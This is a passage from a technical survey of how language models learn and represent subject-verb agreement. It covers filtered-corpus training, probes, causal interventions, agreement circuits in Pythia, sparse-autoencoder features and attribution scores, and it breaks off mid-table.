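Hobbs and McCoy controlled the whole training text, so their small transformers had no earlier learning to draw on. The only clue to which noun a verb agrees with was how often each noun and verb appeared together, which the parameter $\alpha$ set. By their formula, the most frequent of a verb's 30 permitted subjects accounts for about 3% of the verb's occurrences at $\alpha=0$, 41% at $\alpha=1.4$ and 83% at $\alpha=3$.

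They trained ten models at each setting and tested them on four types of sentence:

| Subject seen with this verb in training | Number of the other nouns | Low $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ near 1.4 | High $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same as subject | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| No | Same as subject | high | high | falling |
| Yes | Different | poor | high | near 100% |
| No | Different | poor | almost perfect | poor |

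The first row is a control, which shows that the models learned the patterns of their training text at every setting. The low scores in the other rows are therefore failures to generalise. At low $\alpha$, the models had sorted nouns into singular and plural but apparently hadn't learned which noun the verb agrees with. At high $\alpha$, roughly the reverse was true. A model can thus acquire one part of the disposition, number or subject, without the other.

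Hobbs and McCoy then looked for the same statistic in natural language. In 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults' speech to children, the subjects of the 100 most frequent verbs fitted $\alpha=1.43$. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match because the artificial language is so simple. They also cite studies in which children, and networks trained on speech to children, make errors with attractors, so a favourable $\alpha$ is evidently not enough for reliable agreement in natural text.

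### Whether classes come before individual words

If a model built its grammar from stored facts about individual words, differences between individual words should appear in its predictions before differences between classes of words. For each verb they studied, Jian and Manning averaged the next-token probabilities of GPT-2 snapshots over natural sentences containing that verb. They compared the averages by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. In these snapshots, differences between classes of verb appeared before differences between individual verbs or at the same time.

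Natural sentences about giving and about going differ in more than the verb, so part of the class difference could come from the other words. This is less of a problem for Jian and Manning's tests on sentence pairs. One test compares "The truck hadn't astounded", whose verb needs an object, with "The truck hadn't fallen", whose verb can't take one. Another compares "The person that they sold the land to" with "The person thinks that they sold the land to". In these tests too, class-level differences appeared as soon as any differences did.

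However, the classes were narrower than those in a grammar book. Predictions in relative clauses began to change at about step 950 for verbs like "speak", but only at about step 1,900 for verbs like "give". The model had therefore first learned something about relative clauses with one class of verb, rather than about relative clauses in general.

Jian and Manning observed training without altering the text. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, generated their own. One of their artificial languages has 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each class, five of them in a fixed order and the sixth at either the beginning or the end. If a model guesses every word at random, a sentence costs $6\log_2 60\approx 35.4$ bits. For a model that knows the grammar but nothing about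 which sentences were in the training text, the cost is

$$\log_2(2\times 10^6)\approx 20.9\text{ bits}$$

A model whose loss on its training sentences falls below 20.9 bits must have memorised something about them. In all three sizes of model that Wang and colleagues trained, the loss on training sentences and on unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. Later, in the two larger models, the training loss dropped below that value while the loss on unseen sentences rose. So here too the models generalised first, and memorisation later made the two larger ones generalise less well.

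A second experiment shows why the training text doesn't determine which computation a model uses. In the training language, any of the 50 words in class M could come before any of the 50 in class N, and P words came before Q words in the same way. No pair occurred more than once. Wang and colleagues gave the models invented embeddings along the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding. Early in training, the models predicted N words for any embedding near the M end.

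After 500,000 steps, the largest model still gave N words a high total probability after real M words, although less than before, but it no longer did so at the exact centre of the M words. It seems to have changed from treating M as a region to treating each M word separately, even though the training text stayed the same. Someone who looked only at its predictions for real words would have missed this change and seen a single disposition getting somewhat worse. Large language models normally see each text only a few times, so this late phase may have no counterpart in them.

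### Removing a construction from the training text

In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove every example of one construction from natural text and train a new model on the rest. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) used this method to study phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't come before a plural. The 100 million words of text contained 2,448 examples. In the test, a model had to rate a correct phrase above four faulty versions, one with the adjective and numeral swapped and three missing either the article, the adjective or the numeral. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

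Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained without the construction still scored 47%. N-gram models of two and four words scored zero even with the full text. In another version of the text, Misra and Mahowald changed the examples to an impossible order, like "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on that version scored only 37% on the impossible order, so they learned it less well than other models learned the real order without any examples. To allow for examples that their search might have missed, Misra and Mahowald also planted 300 phrases in an impossible order, which made almost no difference to how the models rated that order.

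To find out what the models had learned from instead, they removed other material and measured the probability the models gave to correct phrases, relative to the frequencies of the words. Removing phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "six months is a long time" lowered this score for the construction. Both treat a plural measure as a single unit, which is a grammatical regularity. Adjectives normally follow "a" about 15 times as often as numerals do, and evening out these frequencies was also among the changes with the largest effects. This difference is a surface statistic, close to a count of two-word sequences. Evening it out affected the four-word n-gram models too, while the other changes hardly affected them. A transformer trained on no examples of the construction apparently used both the grammatical regularity and the surface statistic.

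Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered fifteen grammatical phenomena out of training text and found that models could still learn them, presumably from indirect evidence in other sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for those sentences. These functions estimate how much a model's preference for the grammatical sentence would change if one training sentence were given more or less weight. For each phenomenon, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain it, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model.

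For all fifteen phenomena, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random ones, but were much more similar to them in structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was indirect evidence for "themselves" in a test sentence about patients who "didn't investigate themselves". Sentences containing the phenomenon itself were most common for one type of agreement with an intervening noun, where they made up about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences and the rest were indirect evidence.

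The losses were generally largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues also selected the influential sentences using test sentences from the same templates as the final test. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect preferences about the templates rather than grammar.

Indirect evidence isn't always enough. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed examples of four phenomena from much larger texts, of up to 5.6 billion tokens. With the largest text, accuracy on three of the four fell to about chance or below. On negative polarity items such as "anymore", it fell from 86% to 54%. The researchers trained only one model per setting, and they chose phenomena that depend on particular words or rare types of sentence, which are harder to learn from other material. By contrast, almost any present-tense sentence with a third-person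 subject is evidence for ordinary subject-verb agreement, so an experimenter could hardly remove all such evidence and leave a text that still resembled normal English.

### Estimating the effect of a statistic without retraining

Retraining a large model for every hypothesis is expensive. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of training data from existing models and their training text. They studied facts rather than syntax because the relevant sentences are easier to identify. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with a place, it might be using the meaning of "born", or just choosing the place that occurs most often with Obama's name.

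A simple correlation can't separate these, because true facts also produce frequent co-occurrences. Elazar and colleagues drew a graph of what they took to cause what, and used it to decide which other variables to hold constant. The standard formula for this adjustment is:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

$X$ is whether a place is the one that occurs most often with the name, $Y$ is whether the model predicts that place, and $z$ is how often the name and the place occur together, grouped into five ranges. The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ by intervention instead of observing it. The effect is the difference between the results for the two values of $X$.

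For the base version of BERT, being the most frequent companion raised the chance of a prediction by an estimated 18.5 percentage points. Being the most frequent word with the phrase ("was born in") raised it by 12.4 points, and an exact match with a training sentence raised it by 3.0. The prompts included altered relations such as "was bought by", for which the most frequent companion is probably wrong. A model that always answered correctly would have shown a companion effect of only 0.2 points, so knowledge of the facts can't explain the 18.5-point effect.

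The estimates assume that the causal graph includes every common cause of the statistic and the prediction, which no data can confirm. Elazar and colleagues call hidden causes the "Achilles heel" of such studies. Later work changed the training text directly. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing co-occurrences from recent training data reduced the learning of facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always giving the most common answer. Removing every mention of the names stopped the learning completely. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) likewise reports that a model can still learn a fact after all sentences that mention both names are removed. Co-occurrence within a sentence therefore has a causal effect on learning, but models also learn facts from text that a search for co-occurrences would miss.

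Elazar and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the same text that BERT had learned from. In RoBERTa the companion effect was only 5.8 points and the effect of the phrase was 16.6, whereas in BERT the companion effect was the larger of the two. They suggest that the models may differ because their training tasks did. Since both models learned from the same co-occurrences, even a complete table of those counts would not be enough to determine which of them a particular model relies on.

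## Finding grammar in a model's internal states and testing its use

Researchers can't determine from the training text what a model relies on, so they have to look inside it. If the model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by the grammatical rule, some internal state must depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the choice of verb must depend on that state. Researchers can use a probe to show that this state exists, but they need an intervention to show that the verb depends on it.

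### What a probe measures

To probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the vector at one layer for each noun, and labels each noun singular or plural. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, keeping the model's weights fixed. If the classifier labels new nouns correctly, the vectors contain information about number in a form the classifier can use.

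Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole sentence trees instead of single labels. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of steps between them in the tree. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", "keys" is one step from "rattle" and "cabinet" is two, although "cabinet" stands right next to the verb. The probe is a matrix $B$, and training adjusts it so that for every pair of words $i$ and $j$

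$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx\Delta_{ij}$$

where $h$ is a word's vector and $\Delta$ the syntactic distance. Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an older network, but not for their baselines. According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plainer account of the method, linking each word to the word closest to it after the transformation gives roughly the tree that a person would draw.

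These distances show that "keys" and "rattle" are grammatically linked, but not that "keys" is the subject. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later version, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link.

Agreement is among the easier grammatical properties to read from a model's internal states. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 147 studies that used probes. Other things being equal, accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for agreement than for negation and words like "ever".

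### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned and not how the model organises its vectors. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels can memorise words, so only how much better it does on the real labels counts as evidence about the model.

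Even a large advantage doesn't show that the model uses the information. Every part of a transformer adds to a running total, so a vector can contain information that no later part uses. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a linear classifier could use to identify a property, then measures how much the model's predictions change. They found that a probe's accuracy in identifying a property was a poor guide to how much removing it changed the predictions.

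*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing models. It trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 transformers and checked whether the models whose syntactic trees the probes recovered most accurately also did best on minimal pairs. It found no significant relationship across the whole test set. The two scores did correlate for the agreement of words like "himself", but a probe with no syntax in it produced a similar correlation. A probe's score therefore can't replace a test of behaviour, though these results don't show that models ignore syntactic trees, since a model might represent trees well and use them badly.

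*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on template sentences in which prepositional phrases of random number came between subject and verb. Probes could read variables describing the sentence's hierarchy, but the model didn't need them to choose the verb. It did need to attend from the verb's position to the subject. Blocking that connection in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50% in three training runs. The template made some such connection necessary because it removed the other cues to number found in ordinary English, but it didn't stop the model from using the hierarchical variables.

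### The agreement gap, necessity and sufficiency

An intervention changes an internal state while the model is running. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of intervention to study agreement in Pythia models. One replaces the values of some parts of the model with their average over many sentences, which removes the information those parts contribute about the current sentence. The other replaces them with the values they take in a matching sentence whose subject is plural instead of singular, or the reverse.

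Take "The key to the cabinet" as the base sentence $b$ and "The keys to the cabinet" as the source sentence $s$. The agreement gap is the average, over many such pairs, of

$$G=\log\frac{P(\text{verb that suits }b)}{P(\text{verb that suits }s)}$$

For a model that gets agreement right, the gap is positive for $b$ and negative for $s$. In the fully trained pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, the gaps were +3.48 and −3.48. The logarithm is natural, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

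Yao and colleagues then measured how far each intervention moves the gap:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G^b-G^{\text{average}}}{G^b}\qquad\text{sufficiency}=\frac{G^b-G^{\text{swap}}}{G^b-G^s}$$

Replacing their final circuit's values with averages left a gap of +0.76, so its necessity is

$$\frac{3.48-0.76}{3.48}\approx 78\%$$

The right verb was then only about twice as probable as the wrong one. Swapping in the values from the other sentence gave a gap of −2.29, so its sufficiency is

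$$\frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)}\approx 83\%$$

After the swap, the model still read "The key to the cabinet" but typically made "are" about ten times as probable as "is".

The sufficiency and necessity percentages are on different scales. At 50% sufficiency the gap is zero and the model has no preference between the verbs, whereas at 50% necessity the gap is still 1.74 and the right verb is nearly six times as probable as the wrong one. A sufficiency score of 83% also doesn't mean that the circuit could choose a verb by itself, because the rest of the model keeps running on the base sentence.

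### Stable behaviour and a changing circuit

Yao and colleagues followed pythia-1b and ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model through 143,000 training steps. Their main sentences had the form "The guard near the doctors" and used 16 subject nouns. A model passed a pair only if it chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, so a model that always chose "is" would score zero.

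Up to step 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, and each passed fewer than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, the median score of the ten smaller runs was 96.9%, and pythia-1b scored 99.0%. These scores had fallen slightly by the end of training, to 91.7% and 94.8% respectively. All of pythia-1b's errors at that point were on sentences where the other noun differed in number from the subject.

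The neurons behind this behaviour changed much more. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of how much each one supports the right verb, then intervened on the highest-ranked ones. At step 2,000 in pythia-1b, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. By step 8,000 it took 42, and by the end of training 31. Once the set was small, it kept mostly the same neurons. In eight of the smaller runs, the number fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58.

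The circuits in the other two runs grew again when training suffered sudden setbacks. In one of these runs, the circuit grew from 35 neurons to 255 and kept only one of the original 35. The model also lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it.

The most important attention heads also changed during training. Early on, two heads in pythia-1b's layer 15 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number to the verb's position. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. At the end of training, its score (the lower of necessity and sufficiency) was 67%, while the score of the head that led at step 2,000 had fallen from 49% to 4%. None of the smaller runs had the same three leading heads at the end as at step 2,000, although the most important head stayed the same in four of them.

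An explanation based on the heads in layer 15 would therefore have been faithful at step 2,000 and mostly false by the end, even though the model's choice of verbs barely changed. A more general explanation, that some neurons register the subject's number and a few late heads carry it to the verb, fits both stages. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for the sparse one.

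### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

The circuit behind the figures of 78% and 83% consists of ten neurons at the subject's position, the attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb.

The ten early neurons detect plurals. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words that aren't nouns. One typical neuron averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on the other words. These neurons respond to singular nouns much as they do to verbs or adjectives.

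The head then carries the information to the verb's position, and almost all of its effect comes from one direction in its 256-dimensional output. Swapping only the component along that direction had a sufficiency of 71%, against 68% for the whole head. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. These figures come from new sentences, since the direction was found by searching for whatever changes the verb and so had to be tested on sentences outside that search. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a study of fifteen languages, adds a control for specificity that uses random labels, much like the control tasks for probes.

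Of the eight late neurons, three push towards the right verb. One of these is active after plural subjects and makes "are", "were" and "have" more likely. Another is active after singular subjects and does the same for the singular forms. The remaining five push towards the wrong verb, and replacing their activations with averages widened the gap between the right and wrong verbs by about 25%. A grammatical description of agreement doesn't account for neurons that oppose it, so it can't fully explain this mechanism, even when the model gets the verb right.

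Yao and colleagues give several reasons not to treat the circuit as the complete mechanism. They chose it partly by hand, adding a few neurons from an earlier analysis to the candidates from their ranking and then removing three of the resulting 21 as redundant. It may not be the smallest or best circuit. One of the layer-15 heads and neurons at the preposition also still carry some information about number.

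They also left out the first MLP at the subject's position, because averaging it did so much general damage. They suggest that this MLP may construct the information that the noun is plural, which the circuit only passes on. If so, the circuit doesn't explain the first step, how the model comes to represent "keys" as plural.

### Where the circuit transfers and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using one type of sentence and then tested it on others, including 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia.

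| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No other noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
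| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | not given | 42% |

Sufficiency was 82% with 13 subject nouns that hadn't been part of the search, and 85% with 36 new verb pairs. It stayed above 80% when the sentences had added adjectives or began with a phrase such as "At the office".

The circuit fails most clearly when an adverb comes before the verb. The model still performed well, with its gap rising slightly to +3.70, but swapping the circuit's values reduced the gap only to +0.56, so some other route must also contribute to the verb after "often". Yao and colleagues suspect that the late neurons work only when the last word before the verb belongs to a noun phrase. The linguistic rule that describes the model's behaviour makes no such distinction, so the circuit covers fewer cases than the rule.

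Values from one type of sentence could often control the verb in another. For example, values from sentences with a prepositional phrase had a sufficiency of 85% in sentences with no other noun. In the opposite direction, sufficiency was only 59%. Yao and colleagues report this as another failure, without determining the reason.

### A mark for plural but not for singular

The ten early neurons suggest that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default. Linguists call such a system privative, as opposed to one that marks each value separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used a different method to reach the same conclusion about Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*.

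The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. In the embeddings, nearly all the features that affected verb number were strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. The exceptions were one feature in Llama and some in Pythia-70m, which appeared only with a set of long relative clauses.

An autoencoder might produce such a pattern by itself, because its training discourages negative values. But it could still have learned a separate feature for singular nouns. Yao and colleagues also found the same asymmetry in individual neurons without using an autoencoder, which makes the finding more convincing.

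Solinsky and Pakhomov also compared the effects of removing and adding a plural feature. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, they measured what fraction of the difference between singular and plural sentences each model's strongest feature produced.

| Model | Plural subject, feature lowered to its singular value | Singular subject, feature raised to its plural value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 |
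| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In the first two models, making a plural subject act as singular was easier than the reverse. In Llama it was harder, so this difference isn't a general consequence of marking only the plural. The case for a privative system rests on the near absence of singular features.

English singular nouns have no number ending, but these models evidently turn the absence of a plural mark into active support for singular verbs such as "is". Near the output, Pythia-70m has a feature that favours singular verbs by default, and plural subjects suppress it. Yao and colleagues' circuit has a neuron in a late layer that becomes active after singular subjects.

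The value used to replace a neuron's activation affects what an intervention appears to show. If a neuron detects plural subjects, replacing its activation with the average over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects leaves it about half active, which pushes a singular sentence towards a plural verb. Setting the activation to zero would change almost nothing in a singular sentence, so the neuron would look necessary for plural subjects only.

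The plural features in Pythia-70m also differ in meaning. One is strongest on words for people, such as "men", "children" and "workers", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third on words from art, learning and religion, such as "songs" and "churches". Each combines grammatical number with meaning, a kind of variable that no grammar names, but their effects combine in shared features that make plural verbs more likely. In Gemma and Llama, one feature dominated in every type of sentence tested. Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that their autoencoders may have split some features that belong together.

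### A cause that the model doesn't normally use

An intervention can find a cause that normally plays no part in the behaviour, just as a probe can find information that a model never uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the end of phrases like "The man that the dogs see", where the next verb should agree with "man". In unaltered sentences, though, the feature depended on whether the noun in the position of "dogs" was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the main subject.

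They concluded that a feature can explain agreement only if it passes two tests. Changing the feature must change the verb, and its ordinary values must separate singular from plural subjects in the sentences under study. Swapping values between matching sentences, as Yao and colleagues did, partly combines the tests, because swapping a neuron's value does nothing if the value is the same in both sentences.

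Another feature, which becomes active when the main subject is plural and promotes plural verbs, passed both tests but contributed to errors in other sentences. Pythia-70m copies it onto every word of a long relative clause, where it can interfere with verbs that have a different subject. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister", but the feature promotes a plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed it from the last word in sentences of this kind, the preference for singular verbs increased. This mechanism explains errors that the grammatical rule alone would not.

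### How many neurons agreement takes

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether researchers need autoencoders at all to find small circuits. They studied agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with four types of sentence and judged each circuit by a measure they call faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

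Here $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. If $m$ is 4.0 for $M$, 3.6 for $C$ and 0 for $\varnothing$ (invented numbers), the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit to its average and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

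About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and the circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found such small circuits partly because they counted neurons just after the nonlinear function. Counting the components of the MLP's output instead gave circuits about a hundred times larger. They also ranked the neurons by a better gradient-based score, which Yao and colleagues later used. The apparent size of a circuit therefore depends on which components researchers count and how they rank them.

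This definition of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the model's average preference, even if nobody knows what its neurons do. Because the formula compares averages, a circuit can also score well when its preference is stronger than the model's on some sentences and weaker on others. The measure is therefore closest to behavioural faithfulness, but it also requires the circuit to consist of the model's own parts.

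A circuit of 200 neurons can still be a long explanation. When Arora and colleagues also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping the neurons and describing the groups.

### Rules or memorised articles in German

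In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) changed a model's weights instead of its internal states. They studied the German words for "the", which depend on the noun's gender and case (its role in the sentence).

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

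The German article "der" appears in several cells of the table of genders and cases. A model might produce it by computing gender and case and looking up the matching cell, or it might associate particular contexts directly with "der".

Drechsel and colleagues hid the article in sentences from German Wikipedia and calculated how each weight would have to change to make a different article more probable. A small network compressed these changes into a single number $h$ and expanded it again into one direction of change. They then moved the model's weights $W$ a short way in that direction:

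$$W'=W+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{dec}(h)$$

They kept $\alpha$ small enough to preserve at least 99% of the model's performance on text without articles.

One direction came from replacing "die" with "der" in the nominative, which corresponds to changing feminine to masculine. If this direction changed gender inside the model, it should make "der" less likely before feminine nouns in the dative, where the masculine form is "dem". Instead, "der" became more likely in five of the six models, all except Llama. Drechsel and colleagues call this spillover, because "der" also became more likely in combinations of gender and case where the rule doesn't predict it.

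They also compared the 1,000 weights that each direction changed most. For directions that swapped the same two articles in different cells, the greatest overlap averaged between 75% and 90%, depending on the articles. In a control group with different articles, it averaged 39%. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations and don't encode the articles strictly by rule.

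The results suggest that the method did not find a switch for gender, but they are weaker evidence that the model has no such switch. A model that computes gender and case perfectly still has to turn the result into the word "der", and it may use the same weights in its later layers for every cell that contains this word. Changing those weights would make "der" more probable in all of these cells, which would also produce the overlap. The small network's training doesn't prevent this, because it taught the network to propose no change for other cells but did not penalise changes that affected them.

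Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction might miss rules that are more distributed or context-dependent. The changes in probability were also small, typically below one percentage point. A more direct test would be to swap an internal state that represents case while leaving gender unchanged. Switching from nominative to dative should then turn "der" into "dem" for masculine nouns and "die" into "der" for feminine ones. If the model only stored links between contexts and words, there would be no reason to expect the same swap to produce both changes.

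### What would justify the label "subject number"

Yao and colleagues' circuit affects the verb, but that doesn't by itself show that the circuit carries "subject number". The evidence that it carries number and the evidence that this number is the subject's come from different parts of the circuit.

The measurements of the ten early neurons support only the label "plural noun", because Yao and colleagues took them on phrases like "The keys", before any verb made the noun a subject. The evidence for "subject" comes from the late neuron that favours plural verbs, which averaged 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. The other noun in these sentences was singular as often as it was plural, so a neuron that responded to the nearest noun would have had similar averages for both kinds of subject.

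The circuit might still follow the first noun, since the subject comes first in most of the sentences. Openings like "At the office, the guard near the doctors" count against this, because their first noun is always singular, yet the model distinguished singular from plural subjects well and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), a study of six models with up to 32 billion parameters, tests a direction associated with verb number on prompts with broken word order, such as "There key near the boxes". But "key" is still the first noun, so success on that prompt wouldn't rule out a first-noun rule.

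Researchers still don't know how the head finds the subject, though they can describe what information it carries. Attention depends on how well a query vector at one position matches a key vector at another, and Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for features in these vectors that mark a noun as the subject. They tested one important head in Pythia-70m by removing features one at a time, and 11.0% of the removals at least halved the head's effect. Removing random directions did the same in 11.6% of cases, so the two researchers abandoned the search.

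The other half of the label, "number", is right only if the later steps depend on the noun's number and not on which noun it is. Showing that the model stores a list of plural nouns would not settle this, because it needs some such list either way. "Key" and "keys" are separate tokens with separate embeddings, and nothing in the tokens themselves shows that one is the plural of the other. English speakers also have to memorise that "children" is plural.

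Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the circuit carries the subject's number rather than the particular noun. When they took the circuit's values from a randomly chosen sentence of the same type whose subject had the other number, sufficiency was still 84%. The donor sentence usually had a different noun, so which noun it is hardly matters to the verb. The head's single direction also supports this, because one direction would be an odd way to transmit a particular entry from a long list.

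Nouns held back from the search, like "lawyers" and "nurses", had still appeared many times in pythia-1b's training data, so testing on them can't show whether the early neurons respond to plurality or to a stored set of familiar words. Telling these apart requires a noun absent from that data, like Studdiford and Misra's "wugs".

A researcher could replace the subject with such a word in the sentences used to test the circuit. If the ten neurons respond only to stored words, they should be equally inactive on "wug" and "wugs", and swapping their values should have almost no effect. If they respond to number, sufficiency should be close to its value for familiar nouns. Studdiford and Misra's interventions generally carried over to the new words, which makes the second outcome more likely, but they used a different model and didn't isolate a circuit of this kind.

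A subject can also be plural without containing a plural noun, as in "The key and the lock". Neurons that detect plural nouns should not activate on such a subject. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the information that the subject is plural must reach the verb in some other way, and "number of a plural-marked subject noun" would be a more accurate label for the circuit than "subject number".

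## Scores that credit a prediction to words in the input

Attribution scores, also called saliency scores, are a simpler kind of explanation than a circuit. They give each word of the input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a high score for "keys" and low scores for the other words seem to show that the model identified the subject.

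Even perfect scores would be weaker evidence than that. The grammatical rule, the rule with gaps and a rule of agreement with the first noun all get "are" from "keys", so a correct score would credit "keys" under any of them. The scores could only rule out something like the bigram rule, which uses only "cabinet". Different methods also often give different scores for the same prediction, so someone has to decide which to believe.

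### Four ways to compute a score

The most direct method is to remove a word and see what changes. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, do this by setting the word's embedding to zero. If $f$ is the output to be explained, such as the logit of "are", and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without word $i$, the score is

$$S_i=f(x)-f(x_{\neg i})$$

This takes a separate run of the model for every word. Gradient times input is a cheaper estimate of the same thing:

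$$S_i=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i$$

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's embedding $x_i$ changes slightly. If the output kept changing at that rate as the embedding shrank to zero, the two scores would be equal. A variant called the gradient norm uses only the size of the gradient, not the embedding.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, follow the output over the whole distance. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, and adds up the gradients along a straight line to the real input:

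$$S_i=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

For text, the paper suggests zero embeddings as the baseline. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. Here the players are the $n$ words in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present:

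$$S_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the same as adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that word $i$ makes. The formula doesn't specify what replaces an absent word in the model's input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, favour giving the absent word its value from a baseline input. They call this method Baseline Shapley, and it also satisfies completeness.

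The methods can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose a model's support for a plural verb is $\min(1,a+b)$, where $a$ is 1 if "these" is present and $b$ is 1 if "keys" is. For "These keys", removing either word alone leaves the support at 1, so deletion scores both words 0. Gradient times input also scores both 0, because the function is flat at that point. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, with a baseline that contains neither word, give each word 1/2.

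### Why "are" rather than "is"

A language model's prediction settles several things at once, including the next word's part of speech, tense, number and meaning. A score for "are" mixes the evidence for all of them. Yin and Neubig therefore explain why a model prefers one word to another. For removal, the contrastive score is

$$S^*_i=\big[f_{\text{are}}(x)-f_{\text{are}}(x_{\neg i})\big]-\big[f_{\text{is}}(x)-f_{\text{is}}(x_{\neg i})\big]$$

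and for gradient times input, $f_{\text{are}}-f_{\text{is}}$ takes the place of $f$. Some invented logits show the difference:

| Input | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
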